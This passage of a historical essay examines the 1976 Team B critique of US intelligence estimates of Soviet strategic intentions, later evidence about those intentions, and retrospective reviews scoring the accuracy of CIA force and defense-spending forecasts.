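4. The armed forces have first call on Soviet resources, so neither the economy nor arms control will hold the buildup back.
5. Soviet leaders have been cautious because they were weaker. As they grow stronger, they will take more risks.

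The panel concluded that Soviet leaders were seeking as much superiority as they could get, ideally enough to leave the United States no effective way to retaliate. Failing that, they would settle for an advantage large enough to make them less afraid than the Americans of using nuclear weapons first.

The panel thought that Soviet leaders would avoid nuclear war if they could, and that they hoped to defeat the West by political and economic means while their missiles discouraged the United States from interfering. It declined to judge whether they would succeed. Pipes later complained, rightly, that journalists and politicians confused seeking superiority with planning an imminent attack.

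Many Western analysts thought that repeated invasions had left Russia obsessed with security. Team B replied that Russia had probably invaded others more often than it had been invaded, and that its leaders had other reasons to prefer the offensive. It argued that they remembered the German surprise attack of 1941, doubted that their own people and the Eastern Europeans would stay loyal through a long defensive war, and expected the first hours of a nuclear war to decide it. But these reasons support the view Team B rejected, because a government that fears surprise attack and disloyalty is insecure, even if it plans to strike first.

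### The forecast for the next ten years

Team B wrote that within ten years Soviet leaders "may well expect to achieve" enough superiority to pursue dominance much more aggressively. They might then use force to challenge vital Western interests directly, believing that the West would give way or lose.

The panel also thought the threat might peak earlier, between 1980 and 1983. It reasoned that the buildup was expensive and that the West might notice the trend and reverse it, so Moscow might have a reason to use its advantage before losing it.

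This is mostly a forecast of what Soviet leaders would expect, which outsiders could hardly check. The panel added that Western actions would be critical to whether, how and when the Soviets pressed their advantage. If no challenge came, that could mean either that the American response had worked or that there had never been a danger.

The events of the period mostly fit the forecast poorly. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 was the kind of risk Team B expected a stronger Soviet Union to take. But Soviet leaders did not send their army into Poland during the crisis of 1980–81, and by the end of 1986 they had made no direct military challenge to NATO. In 1981 they ordered their intelligence officers abroad to look for signs that the United States was preparing a nuclear first strike. Leaders who believed they were close to winning the competition would have had less reason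 to fear such an attack.

### What the agencies believed

Team B oversimplified when it charged that the drafters of NIEs saw Soviet policy as essentially defensive. In a March 1963 estimate, published by the State Department as *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63*, the agencies said that Soviet military power served both to defend the Soviet system and to support its expansion. They expected the Soviet Union to deter general war while pursuing its foreign policy by other means.

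Team B had a better case when it attacked particular judgments. In a 1972 estimate, for example, the agencies stated that the Soviet Union had concluded that clear superiority was "not now feasible." Team B found no evidence for this in that estimate or any other. The statement was a guess about what Soviet leaders believed, but readers could easily have taken it for a finding.

Air Force intelligence had been making an argument much like Team B's since 1960. Garthoff recounts that in February of that year, the other agencies agreed that Soviet forces were meant primarily to deter attack. The Air Force dissented because it believed Soviet leaders wanted superiority decisive enough to either force their will on the United States or destroy it with acceptable losses to themselves. Versions of this dissent appeared in most NIEs on the subject for the next thirty years.

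In December 1960 the Air Force warned of a critical 24-month period in which Soviet leaders might sense an advantage and make the United States choose between war and backing down. The Cuban missile crisis came within that period, but Soviet leaders had put missiles in Cuba partly because they were behind, and they backed down.

In the main text of the December 1976 estimate, NIE 11-3/8-76, the agencies moved partway toward Team B's position. They judged that the Soviet Union was striving for forces that would leave it better off than the United States if war came. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented because it did not believe that Soviet leaders regarded the ability to win or survive a nuclear war as a practical goal for the foreseeable future. The Air Force, the Army, the DIA and the energy agency's intelligence office also dissented, but because they thought Soviet leaders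 considered the goal attainable.

The next month the agencies issued a separate estimate of Soviet objectives, NIE 11-4-77. In *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence (Bush)*, Bush told the estimate's readers there was "very little hard evidence" about those objectives. He let two lines of argument stand and did not ask the agencies which they supported.

| Question | Soviet leaders think decisive superiority is attainable | Soviet leaders do not count on it |
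|---|---|---|
| How do they see the West? | In a long decline, despite periodic recoveries | Resilient, and perhaps rearming |
| How do they see their own economy and the quarrel with China? | Serious problems, but not crippling ones | Heavy handicaps |
| What are their military programs for? | Reaching a war-winning capability step by step | Keeping pace, and taking an advantage where they can |
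| What do they expect in ten years? | To be closer to decisive superiority | No decisive shift |

The agencies agreed on more than the public argument about Team B suggested. They all accepted that Soviet leaders wanted military advantage and had a doctrine that called for the ability to fight, survive and win a nuclear war. They also accepted that Soviet leaders had never embraced mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked, so that neither gains by striking first. But they agreed that Soviet leaders recognized mutual deterrence as a fact they would find very hard to change.

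They therefore disagreed only about whether Soviet leaders believed they could escape that condition. Evidence that Soviet leaders wanted superiority, or had plans for fighting a war, could not settle this, because people prepare for many disasters that they do not expect to survive intact.

Team B thought the intensity of the Soviet buildup had no parallel in the century except Nazi rearmament in the 1930s. NIE 11-4-77, the agencies' own estimate, instead emphasized that Soviet programs had grown more or less steadily for two decades, with no acceleration in the last few years. Steady growth is consistent with a long-term plan for superiority, but also with a bureaucracy whose budget rises a little every year.

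### Whether the same forces could serve deterrence

Evidence helps to choose between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the other. Much of Team B's physical evidence does not meet this condition.

US intelligence had identified more than 700 Soviet facilities hardened against nuclear attack, about half of them for the high command and major headquarters. Team B called this clear evidence of a desire to fight a nuclear war rather than deter one. But the hardened posts would have been useful under either policy, because a country that relies on retaliation also needs commanders who can survive a first strike and order the response.

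Accurate missiles with many warheads are stronger evidence, because a country can threaten cities without being able to hit silos. They show that Soviet planners wanted to destroy American missiles if war came. Even so, the planners may have seen this as part of deterrence. According to NIE 11-4-77, Soviet doctrine sets a goal of war-winning capabilities "and then defines this posture as the best deterrent." On this view, an enemy is least likely to attack a country that can fight well. Team B knew the argument and accused the NIEs of wrongly treating deterrence and war-fighting as alternatives. But if the two went together, preparations for war could not show that deterrence was a secondary aim.

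American forces also exceeded what deterrence required. The panel acknowledged this when it criticized the NIEs for judging Soviet forces only by their ability to retaliate, pointing out that the United States treated the ability to destroy Soviet society as "only one of several criteria" for its own forces. During the 1970s the United States put multiple warheads on 550 Minuteman missiles and on the missiles of 31 submarines. In January 1977 the agencies listed the B-1 bomber, the Trident submarine, the MX missile and long-range cruise missiles as American programs that Soviet leaders might see as a bid for superiority.

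Pipes unintentionally supplies two more examples. He opens his 1986 essay with Weinberger's remark that a secretary of defense who did not prepare to prevail in a nuclear war deserved impeachment. He also welcomes a 1980 presidential directive for the United States to aim mainly at Soviet military and political targets and prepare for a long nuclear war. A Soviet analyst using Team B's method could have concluded from both that the United States meant to fight and win such a war. Pipes, however, accepted American officials' explanation that they were strengthening deterrence.

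His answer to such comparisons was that, by his count, the Soviet Union deployed eleven new strategic systems in the 1970s and the United States one. The Soviet Union also had extensive air defenses and a civil defense program, for which he saw no American counterpart. Both contradict the idea that each side should leave its people exposed. These differences were real and support the claim that Soviet leaders took survival in a nuclear war more seriously than American leaders did, but they do not show that Soviet leaders expected to win one.

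Pipes also cited Andrei Sakharov, the Soviet physicist and dissident, who warned in 1975 that missiles with several warheads would make a first strike attractive. Sakharov's warning applied to "either side," so it was about the weapons rather than a specifically Soviet ambition.

### The submarine detector nobody had found

American missile submarines were the main obstacle to any Soviet hope of winning, since they could retaliate even if every silo and airfield was destroyed. To remove that threat, the Soviet Union would have had to find the submarines in the open ocean. Navies mostly detect submarines by listening for them, and Soviet listening equipment was less advanced than American equipment. But Soviet scientists were also working on non-acoustic detection, which looks for other traces, such as a disturbance in the earth's magnetic field or a wake at the surface.

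The agencies had judged in 1975 that the Soviet Union had "little potential" for success within ten years. Team B's response was reasonable. It noted that the NIEs themselves admitted to large gaps in what the United States knew about the research, and that the Navy tightly controlled much of the relevant evidence. It argued that the chance of a Soviet success was not zero, and it proposed a full review by scientists with no stake in the result.

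The panel found the absence of a deployed non-acoustic system "difficult to understand" given how much the Soviet Union had spent, and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed some without being noticed. Anne Hessing Cahn, a former official of the US arms control agency, objected in *Team B: The Trillion-Dollar Experiment* (1993) that the panel had turned the failure to find a system into evidence that there might be one.

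Bayes' rule, applied earlier to the search for missile sites, also shows the error in this reasoning. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the research produced a working system, and a 90 percent chance that such a system would escape notice. After looking and finding nothing, the analyst should lower the first estimate to about 18 percent. When a system would be well concealed, finding nothing lowers the probability only slightly, but it can never raise it. Heavy spending justified a higher starting estimate, which should still have fallen when no system was found.

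Some Soviet submarines carried sensors for following another submarine's wake. There is no public evidence that the Soviet Union could ever use them to locate the American missile submarines as a group, which was the question the agencies had been trying to answer.

Team B treated missing evidence inconsistently. When it found no evidence of a submarine detector, it left open the possibility that one existed. But because Soviet military writers paid little attention to arms control, it inferred that arms control mattered little to Soviet strategy. It also stressed that there was "no evidence" that Soviet planners had accepted American ideas about deterrence, and treated this as a sign that they had not.

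### What could have counted against the argument

Team B did not say what evidence would change its mind, and it had explanations for most of the evidence that might have. It argued that Soviet leaders who behaved cautiously were waiting until they were stronger, and that when they told Westerners nobody could win a nuclear war, they were trying to influence foreign opinion. If they signed an arms control agreement, Team B thought they had probably given up only what they would have given up anyway.

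Any of these explanations might have been correct in a particular case; Soviet officials did lie to foreigners, for example. But together the explanations left few observations that could have distinguished a Soviet Union bent on victory from one that was hostile and heavily armed but deterred.

Pipes faced this problem in 1986, when Stoertz argued in a letter to *Commentary* that Soviet behavior since 1977 cast doubt on the panel's view. Pipes conceded that Soviet military writers had toned down their claims about winning a nuclear war. He argued that publicity about Team B had shown Soviet leaders how much such boasts hurt them abroad, and pointed out that Brezhnev first called nuclear war unwinnable in January 1977, just after the story broke. The timing gives his explanation some support, but Pipes had taken the boasts as evidence of what Soviet leaders believed, and he did not consider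 that their disappearance might mean those beliefs had changed.

The panel could have named some tests of its argument. Its fifth premise implied that Soviet leaders would take greater risks against the West as their forces improved, so continued caution after 1980 should have lowered confidence in it. Its fourth implied that they would not give up military strength to help the economy, so evidence that they had done so would have counted against it. Secret Soviet documents that described nuclear war as unwinnable would also have weakened the panel's argument, as would a treaty under which the Soviet Union gave up more than the United States did.

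Some of these things did happen later. In 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty under which the Soviet Union destroyed more missiles than the United States, and in December 1988 he announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 men. Gorbachev came to power in 1985, so his decisions cannot prove what Brezhnev wanted in 1976, but they do contradict Team B's claim that the Soviet system itself ruled out such choices.

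### Missile defenses, lasers, shelters and the economy

The panel's warnings about particular programs are easier to check. Team B thought the agencies underrated Soviet missile defense. It argued that mobile radars and interceptors, combined with the thousands of antiaircraft missiles already in place, "could produce a significant ABM [anti-ballistic missile] capability." The Soviet Union later deployed a mobile system, the SA-12, that could intercept some shorter-range missiles. It also built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the 1972 treaty on missile defense, as Soviet officials admitted in 1989. But it never deployed a nationwide defense, and its only system against long-range missiles was the one around Moscow that the treaty allowed.

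The panel judged that the Soviet effort on directed energy, meaning lasers and particle beams, was of a magnitude "that it is difficult to overestimate." The Soviet Union did spend heavily on this research, but analysts overestimated what it had produced. In 1989 a group of American scientists and members of Congress visited a laser at the Sary Shagan test range that US officials had described as a possible weapon, and found it far too weak to be one. The panel was wrong to infer from the spending that Soviet scientists expected success soon, and to hint that they might be right.

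Team B also warned about a mobile ICBM, the SS-16. It shared its first two stages with the SS-20, a medium-range missile that the Soviet Union was about to deploy in large numbers, so Soviet crews might have turned SS-20s into ICBMs by adding a third stage. In the 1979 SALT treaty, the Soviet Union agreed not to produce, test or deploy the SS-16. US officials suspected that it kept some anyway, but the mass conversion never happened, and the Soviet Union scrapped its SS-20s under a 1987 treaty. Team B was right that Soviet leaders wanted mobile ICBMs but wrong about how they would get them. CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict, 1982-92* still projected mobile solid-fuel ICBMs for the middle to late 1980s, but as new designs rather than converted SS-20s.

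Civil defense is the panel's best case. The panel argued that the agencies had neglected a serious Soviet program, with a staff of about 50,000 and costs equivalent to a billion dollars a year. In January 1977 the agencies acknowledged that the program was "more extensive and better developed" than they had believed. In their joint study of 1978, they estimated that it had a staff of more than 100,000 and would have cost about $2 billion a year in the United States.

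The panel was much less accurate about what the shelters could achieve. A 1969 Soviet manual claimed that civil defense could hold losses to between 5 and 8 percent of the urban population. Team B reported that analyses by the US Strategic Air Command supported this claim, and saw no reason the Soviet Union would miss its goal of fewer than 10 million casualties. In the 1978 study, the agencies estimated that Soviet casualties would be well over 100 million with only a few hours' warning. With a week or more to evacuate the cities, casualties might fall to the low tens of millions, but an evacuation that long would also have alerted the United States.

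The panel was most confident, and most mistaken, about the economy. It wrote that the Soviet Union's "large and expanding" national product did not limit its strategic forces and was unlikely to do so in the foreseeable future. CIA analysts later concluded that Soviet weapons purchases had stopped growing at about the time the panel was writing. In January 1977 the agencies were more careful. They agreed that Soviet leaders did not feel compelled to put other goals ahead of defense, but thought that "severe and prolonged economic stringencies" could force them to, which is roughly what happened under Gorbachev.

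### What Soviet officers said after the Cold War

After the Soviet Union collapsed, researchers could question some of the people whose intentions Team B had tried to infer. John Hines, Ellis Mishulovich and John Shull interviewed former generals, General Staff officers, weapons designers and defense industry officials for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, and drew on those interviews in *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985* (1995).

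Much of what they heard supports Team B's view of Soviet doctrine. Soviet planners had not accepted American theories of mutual vulnerability as a guide to building forces, so an analyst who assumed that the General Staff thought like Robert McNamara would have badly misunderstood it. The planners prepared in detail to fight a nuclear war, valued numerical superiority, and for years planned to launch first if they became convinced that an American attack was coming.

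The researchers found in their interviews that the Soviet high command understood how devastating a nuclear war would be and believed that the country had to avoid one. These findings do not support the claim that Soviet leaders expected to win. General Andrian Danilevich, a senior General Staff officer, described a 1972 briefing on the likely results of an American first strike, which included 80 million Soviet dead. He said Brezhnev was visibly frightened. In a related exercise, Brezhnev had to press a button to launch missiles with dummy warheads. His hand trembled, and he repeatedly asked his defense minister to assure him that it was only an exercise.

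The researchers concluded that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how far Soviet leaders were deterred. Former officials they interviewed also described a defense industry powerful enough to deliver more weapons than the armed forces had requested, including some that the military did not want. If factory managers and ministries drove part of the buildup, its size was a poor guide to what the leadership planned to do with it.

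This evidence also has weaknesses. The witnesses were speaking years later, to Americans, about a state that had failed, and they had reason to present themselves as prudent. Most were officers and engineers, and hardly any had sat in the Politburo, which made the final decisions. But they also admitted to plans for striking first, so not all of their testimony was flattering.

### The continuing argument over Team B

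Pipes defends the panel mainly on its method. He argues that nobody can assess a capability without some view of its purpose. His example is a knife, which means something different when the leader of a street gang buys it than when a chef does. Analysts who decline to study a rival's purposes will assume, without noticing, that those purposes resemble their own. Pipes blamed this error, called mirror-imaging, on the influence of scientists who expected every rational person to reach the same conclusions about nuclear weapons. He wanted analysts to read what Soviet officers wrote for each other in journals whose censors allowed nothing that contradicted official policy.

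He was right that the agencies needed to study doctrine more closely, and Stoertz gave the rival panels some of the credit when later estimates did so. The weak point in his case is that an analyst following the knife comparison has to find out who the buyer is, and Team B had largely decided what the Soviet Union intended before it examined the weapons.

The editors at NIPP, the policy institute that reprinted parts of the report in 2025, argue that by the late 1970s official estimates of Soviet programs had become "divorced from reality." They credit Team B with exposing mirror-imaging, political pressure, rivalry between agencies and the habit of judging each weapons program in isolation. They believe some of these faults still distort American assessments of adversaries. Their description of the estimates fits the missile forecasts of the 1960s well but not those of the late 1970s, when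 the agencies were expecting new Soviet weapons too early and overestimating the accuracy of Soviet missiles.

Garthoff judges that nearly all of Team B's criticisms of the NIE turned out to be wrong, and that its corrections consistently raised the estimate of the threat. He also objects more broadly that American analysts, in the agencies as well as on Team B, treated Soviet intentions as fixed and rarely considered that Soviet programs might be responses to American ones. Team B explicitly argued that there was no evidence that American actions were a main influence on long-term Soviet planning. Garthoff notes that Soviet intelligence seems to have exaggerated Western hostility in much the same way, and that both sides always assumed the other would start any war.

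Cahn is mainly concerned with the consequences, arguing that claims of Soviet superiority helped justify the trillion-dollar American buildup of the 1980s against a country already in decline. Pipes agrees that the panel had influence. He counts nearly thirty early Reagan appointees from the Committee on the Present Danger, a lobbying group that shared the panel's outlook and that Paul Nitze of Team B had helped found. Neither can show how much of the buildup would have happened without the panel, since the invasion of Afghanistan and the continuing Soviet weapons programs were pushing American policy in the same direction.

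## Checking forecasts against what was built and spent

By the late 1980s, many of the agencies' ten-year forecasts from around the time of Team B had reached their final year, and CIA analysts compared them with the forces the Soviet Union had built. They found that every NIE on Soviet intercontinental forces from 1974 to 1986 had predicted that the Soviet Union would replace old weapons with new ones faster than it did.

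They finished this review in April 1989. The CIA analysts Robert Hewitt, John Ashton and John Milligan wrote an earlier one in February 1976, which covered the estimates of 1966 to 1975. Garthoff reprints the main findings of both.

### How to score a series of forecasts

A scorer should judge each forecast by the date it originally gave. Garthoff reports that in 1972 the agencies estimated that a new Soviet heavy bomber would enter service in 1978. They postponed the date repeatedly, and the bomber appeared in 1988, in very small numbers. Checking only whether the Soviet Union ever built a new heavy bomber would make the 1972 forecast look correct, and comparing each estimate with the previous year's would show a series of small delays instead of a ten-year error.

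Ranges need a different test, because a narrow range may miss and a wide one may be useless. One common score penalizes both faults:

penalty = width of the range + (2 ÷ accepted chance of a miss) × distance from the range to the outcome

For a range given with 80 percent confidence, the penalty is its width plus 10 times the distance of any miss (2 divided by the 20 percent chance of a miss). In 1970 the agencies' alternative forces ran from 1,350 to 2,100 ICBM launchers, and the Soviet Union ended up with 1,601, so the penalty is the width, 750. A hypothetical range of 1,650 to 1,850 would have missed by 49 launchers, but its penalty would have been slightly lower, at 200 + 490 = 690. The agencies seldom said how confident they were in their ranges, so a scorer has to assume a confidence level.

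The scorer also has to check the numbers behind a total, since errors in them can cancel out. To look for bias, the scorer subtracts the outcome from each forecast and keeps the sign. Unbiased forecasters should miss high about as often as they miss low, so a long run of misses on one side suggests a shared wrong assumption.

### The 1976 review

The February 1976 review was probably the one William Colby had offered in place of an outside team. Most of its conclusions are favorable, although a member of the advisory board's staff later called it damning.

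| What the agencies estimated | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
| Features and missions of new weapons | Good once testing began, and usually well before the weapon entered service |
| Deployment already under way | Generally good, but weak in the mid-1960s |
| How many ICBMs the Soviet Union would build | Far too low in the 1960s |
| Missile defenses beyond Moscow | Too high |
| Air defenses | Easier to forecast, though the number of SA-5 missiles was too high for a time |
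| Improvements in quality | Mixed |
| Ability to find American missile submarines | Correctly judged to be very low |
| Soviet aims | Too little sense of Soviet determination in the 1960s |

Even the good record on new weapons included mistakes. Analysts estimated the range of the SS-N-8, a submarine-launched missile, at 3,100 nautical miles, or 3,500 at most, but in late 1972 it flew 4,200. They had misjudged how much of the missile's propellant capacity the Soviets were using. The opposite mistake had inflated estimates of the Backfire's range.

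The agencies also foresaw that the Soviet Union would put multiple warheads on its ICBMs, but they did not foresee that it would greatly increase the weight the missiles could carry. Soviet engineers fitted much larger missiles into silos of the same diameter, partly by using a new launch technique. Nobody had anticipated this, although analysts had studied missile size for the SALT talks.

The reviewers blamed the low ICBM forecasts on estimators who had been too impressed by the difficulty of catching up with the United States. The estimators had also underrated the political, institutional and above all military pressure in Moscow to keep building. Their forecasts for missile defenses were too high. They knew the system around Moscow had serious weaknesses, but they expected the Soviet Union to deploy flawed and expensive defenses, as it had before. In the late 1960s some NIEs allowed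 for as many as 7,000 interceptor launchers.

The reviewers checked some estimates against other estimates. They judged past statements about Soviet aims by the agencies' "present perceptions and judgments," which were also opinions. They also concluded that the agencies had expected accurate Soviet missiles too soon "if the current estimates are correct," but Soviet records later showed that those estimates were too high as well.

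A scorer should treat an estimate's wording and its numbers separately, as one of their findings shows. They thought the 1972 NIE had given too hopeful an impression of Soviet interest in a stable relationship with the United States. But its force projections were as ambitious as the programs the Soviet Union was carrying out in 1976, and in some cases more so.

In 1976, the reviewers saw no discernible problem with the forecasts of force levels for the previous few years. The 1972 SALT agreements had capped the number of missile launchers, which made those levels much easier to predict. But the agencies were already misjudging how quickly the Soviet Union would modernize the weapons within that total, which was their next large mistake. The reviewers could not have checked those forecasts at the time, because most were for dates up to ten years away.

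### The 1989 review and the slow modernization

In 1975 the agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would replace more than 90 percent of its missiles and bombers by 1985. It replaced fewer than 60 percent, which in a force of about 2,500 was at least 750 short of the prediction. The agencies expected it to replace 94 percent of its old heavy bombers, but the only replacements were some newer-model Bears, which made up about 15 percent of the heavy bomber force.

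Whether they assumed a high, moderate or low level of Soviet effort, the agencies expected new weapons to enter service earlier than they did, and factories and crews to deploy them faster than they did. These errors multiply, as an example with invented figures shows. If analysts expect a missile to enter service in two years and the Soviet Union to deploy 60 a year after that, they will forecast 480 missiles at the end of ten years. If the missile arrives two years late and the Soviet Union deploys 40 a year, the total is 240.

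The 1989 reviewers checked the forecast dates for 17 weapon systems that the agencies had expected to become operational since 1970. The forecasts were too early for ten systems, accurate for six and too late for one. If early and late errors were equally likely, the chance of at least ten of the eleven errors being early would be about 0.6 percent. Bad luck is still a poor explanation even though the systems were not fully independent, since one mistaken belief could affect several dates.

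The reviewers said the forecast dates were too early because analysts had misunderstood what the Soviet military thought it needed, the Soviet Union had slowed some programs to comply with arms control limits, and other programs had run into serious and expensive technical problems.

Analysts based their forecasts of deployment rates on the missile buildup of the late 1960s, a pace the Soviet Union never came close to again. The agencies had failed to foresee that buildup, then treated it as normal. When analysts expected a missile's successor too soon, they sometimes also misjudged the missile itself, forecasting that the Soviet Union would deploy it quickly and retire it just as quickly to make room.

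The 1985 NIE, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict*, forecast that the Soviet Union would replace nearly all its intercontinental missiles and bombers by the mid-1990s. CIA's *Soviet Forces and Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict Through the Mid-1990s* (1986) repeated the forecast in almost the same words. By early 1989, more than a third of the forecast period had passed, but only about 10 percent of the ICBM force was new. Replacement could still have sped up, since many of the new weapons were already in production or flight testing. In a December 1988 estimate, released by CIA, the agencies again forecast extensive modernization, but now by the late 1990s.

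### A correct total from two wrong numbers

After SALT capped launchers, the number of warheads became a more useful measure of Soviet strength. The agencies began forecasting it in 1970, and through 1977 the actual number always fell within their range. This was easier when the range was wide, as in 1973 and 1974, when it included a high case with twice as many warheads as the Soviet Union deployed.

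The 1989 reviewers credited the agencies with good estimates for the early 1970s of how many warheads each ICBM would carry and how quickly the missiles would arrive. They called the success of the mid-1970s fortuitous because two errors had offset each other. The agencies had expected submarine missiles to carry only about half as many warheads as they eventually did, but had expected the Soviet Union to deploy multiple-warhead missiles much faster than it could.

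| Invented example | New missiles | Warheads per missile | Total warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 600 | 3 | 1,800 |
| Outcome | 300 | 6 | 1,800 |
| Forecast after correcting only the warheads per missile | 600 | 6 | 3,600 |

Both inputs in the example are wrong by a factor of two, but the total is correct. An analyst who then learns the true number of warheads per missile and corrects only that number will double the forecast, making it twice the true total.

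Something similar may have happened after 1977. From 1978 through 1985, even the low end of the agencies' range was above the actual number of Soviet warheads. By then analysts had had more chance to learn how many warheads the submarine missiles carried, but they still expected modernization to go faster than it did. Garthoff notes that the agencies also raised their projections after the United States failed to ratify the 1979 SALT treaty, because they assumed that its limits no longer applied. That cannot explain the high estimate of 1978, which predates the treaty.

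From then on, the agencies often presented separate forecasts for what the Soviet Union would do if it observed the SALT limits, if it suddenly broke out of them and if there were no limits. A fair check would use only the forecast whose condition came closest to being met. But the agencies presented the alternatives as equally valid, and Garthoff thinks the higher ones made readers expect a much larger buildup than took place.

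### Putting a price on Soviet forces

CIA economists also tried to estimate how much effort the Soviet Union was putting into its forces. Published Soviet statistics were too few and too flawed to answer this, so the economists built up their own figures:

defense spending = sum of (quantity of each item or activity × its price)

They did this in two currencies. The dollar estimate measured what it would cost to reproduce Soviet forces and activities in the United States. The ruble estimate measured what they cost the Soviet economy. The economists divided the ruble estimate by their estimate of Soviet gross national product (GNP) to get the defense burden.

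CIA's *A Dollar Cost Comparison of Soviet and US Defense Activities 1966-76* put the Soviet total for 1976 at about $120 billion, a third more than the United States spent. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown called the dollar estimates the best single measure of the two countries' efforts. But the CIA priced Soviet soldiers at American rates of pay. To use invented figures, 4 million soldiers at $10,000 each cost $40 billion. If Congress raises American military pay by 10 percent, the estimated cost of the Soviet army rises by $4 billion, although the army has not changed. Pricing American forces in rubles would create the opposite distortion, because advanced American equipment would have been very expensive for Soviet industry to make.

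Cost estimates could also show that a forecast was implausible. In one case, CIA economists objected that an NIE's figures for fighter aircraft and missiles were unrealistically high. They calculated that building that many would slow the growth of heavy industry and require a much larger electronics industry than anyone was predicting. Cost estimates could not confirm a forecast, however, since one that the Soviet Union could afford might still be wrong.

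### Why the burden nearly doubled in 1976

In May 1976 the CIA announced a large change in its ruble estimates. Noren gives the old and new figures in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*.

| Estimate | Before May 1976 | From May 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in 1970 (billions of 1970 rubles) | 29 | 40–50 |
| Spending in 1975 (billions of 1970 rubles) | 34 | 55–60 |
| Annual growth, 1970–75 | 3% | 4–5% |
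| Share of GNP | Less than 8% | 11–13% |

About 90 percent of the increase came from new information about Soviet prices and costs, not from the discovery of a larger force. The CIA's estimate of what the Soviet force would cost in dollars hardly changed. If analysts learn that a tank costs 200,000 rubles instead of 100,000, they double the estimated cost of the tanks, but the number of tanks stays the same.

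The new figures meant that Soviet industry used far more resources to produce the same weapons than analysts had thought. This could suggest that Soviet leaders valued military power enough to make large sacrifices for it, or that they were running an inefficient economy that could not support the effort indefinitely. The economic burden was therefore weak evidence of their intentions.

The revision also changed the apparent trend. The press account *The CIA's Goof in Assessing the Soviets* reports that the old figures had shown the military share of GNP falling from about 12 percent in the mid-1950s to about 6 percent in the mid-1970s. The revised figures showed no such decline. An analyst who had cited the falling share as a sign that Soviet leaders were turning toward civilian needs could no longer have done so.

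Many officials and legislators found the change alarming. A Senate committee staff member and a senior Pentagon official later told an outside panel that such large revisions had damaged confidence in the CIA's figures. Noren, who worked on the estimates and has some reason to defend them, points out that the CIA lost this confidence just as better collection was improving its knowledge of the forces themselves.

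### The slowdown that analysts missed

The CIA's *Estimated Soviet Defense Spending in Rubles* (1977) still put the growth of Soviet defense spending at 4 to 5 percent a year. As late as April 1981, after a study that drew on more than 40 research projects, CIA analysts expected the rise to continue through the 1980s. They reasoned that Soviet leaders needed the money for all the weapons under development. They calculated that the military share of GNP could rise from about one-eighth to more than one-sixth by 1990 if the trend continued while the economy grew by 2 percent a year or less.

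A 1982 reassessment found that Soviet military spending had grown by an average of only about 2 percent a year since 1976, and that spending on weapons had hardly grown at all. Over six years, growth of 2 percent a year raises spending by 13 percent, compared with 30 percent at the earlier estimate of 4.5 percent a year.

Noren concedes that the CIA "missed the boat" in the late 1970s. Senior officials in the CIA and the Defense Department strongly resisted the new figures, since President Reagan was then expanding American forces. The CIA published them in 1983 after carefully checking the weapon counts behind them. A later draft paper, which the CIA never issued, suggested that Soviet planners had deliberately built the slower growth into their five-year plan for 1976–80.

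The Defense Intelligence Agency eventually agreed with the CIA. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows* describes a 1986 joint report in which the two agencies accepted growth of about 2 percent and moved the start of the slowdown back to 1974. A year earlier, Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director, had suggested that Soviet leaders may have found the foreign threat manageable and their existing level of weapons purchases sufficient.

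Soviet forces kept growing during the plateau in purchases because the Soviet Union was still buying weapons at a high, steady rate. In the late 1970s it added about 1,000 strategic warheads a year. But the plateau fits the finding that it modernized more slowly than the NIEs predicted. The agencies could have used the plateau to question those predictions from 1983 on, but they kept overestimating modernization in every NIE through 1986. Their one reasonable defense is that the total covered every kind of weapon, so spending on missiles could have risen while spending on other weapons fell.

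The estimates of the burden were never fully settled. In the joint report, the two agencies put it at 12 to 14 percent of GNP in the early 1970s and 15 to 17 percent in the early 1980s. In the CIA's later figures, at 1982 prices, it stayed between 14 and 16 percent from 1960 to 1990. The choice of prices can therefore affect whether the burden seems to be rising. The NIE reviewers could compare their forecasts with photographs of missiles, but the economists could check an old spending estimate only against a newer one, usually based on the same weapon counts.

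### When the forecast's conditions change

Arms control makes the scores in both reviews harder to interpret. Throughout the 1970s the agencies accurately predicted the number of Soviet missiles and bombers, mainly because they correctly expected the Soviet Union to observe the SALT limits. This accuracy does not show that they could have predicted the size of an unrestricted force.

A treaty can also make a forecast look worse than it was. The missile defense treaty, as amended in 1974, limited each side to one site with 100 launchers, so nobody can know how many of the 7,000 forecast launchers the Soviet Union would otherwise have built. The forecast was probably too high anyway, because the Soviet Union had failed to finish even the Moscow system. The 1989 reviewers named treaty limits as one reason weapons arrived late, but their summary does not separate those delays from delays caused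 by technical trouble.

Garthoff points out that the estimates could influence American policy and, through it, the Soviet forces they were meant to forecast. According to Podvig, alarm over the Minuteman silos opened the way for the MX, the Trident II submarine missile and eventually the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defense program. Soviet spending on missiles and aircraft then jumped between 1985 and 1987, and Noren leaves open whether the American buildup was a cause. If it was, a high forecast might have become more accurate because Americans had acted on it.

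The 1989 reviewers recommended that each annual estimate include a comparison with every projection from the previous ten years, because small yearly adjustments could hide a lasting error. They also wanted analysts to define high and low forecasts by specific political, economic or military events instead of by general levels of Soviet effort. A scorer could then check which events had occurred before judging the numbers. The reviewers cited economic difficulty as one factor that earlier estimators had given little weight. The Soviet Union broke up less than three years later, so the forecasts for the mid-1990s cannot be scored against an actual Soviet force.

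## Two diagnoses of the errors: mirror-imaging and worst-casing

Critics of the NIEs agreed that the estimates contained large errors but disagreed about the cause. Team B and followers of Albert Wohlstetter blamed mirror-imaging. They argued that American analysts, who thought nuclear war would be suicidal and wanted only enough missiles to deter one, assumed Soviet leaders felt the same way and so underestimated the threat. Garthoff, Anne Hessing Cahn and others put more weight on worst-casing, which leads analysts to overestimate a threat.

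Both camps had good examples. Most of the 51 forecasts Wohlstetter studied were too low, while Cahn wrote about the alarm of the 1970s, when most errors were overestimates. Choosing between the diagnoses requires cases in which mirror-imaging and worst-casing would produce different errors.

### Team B's critique of method

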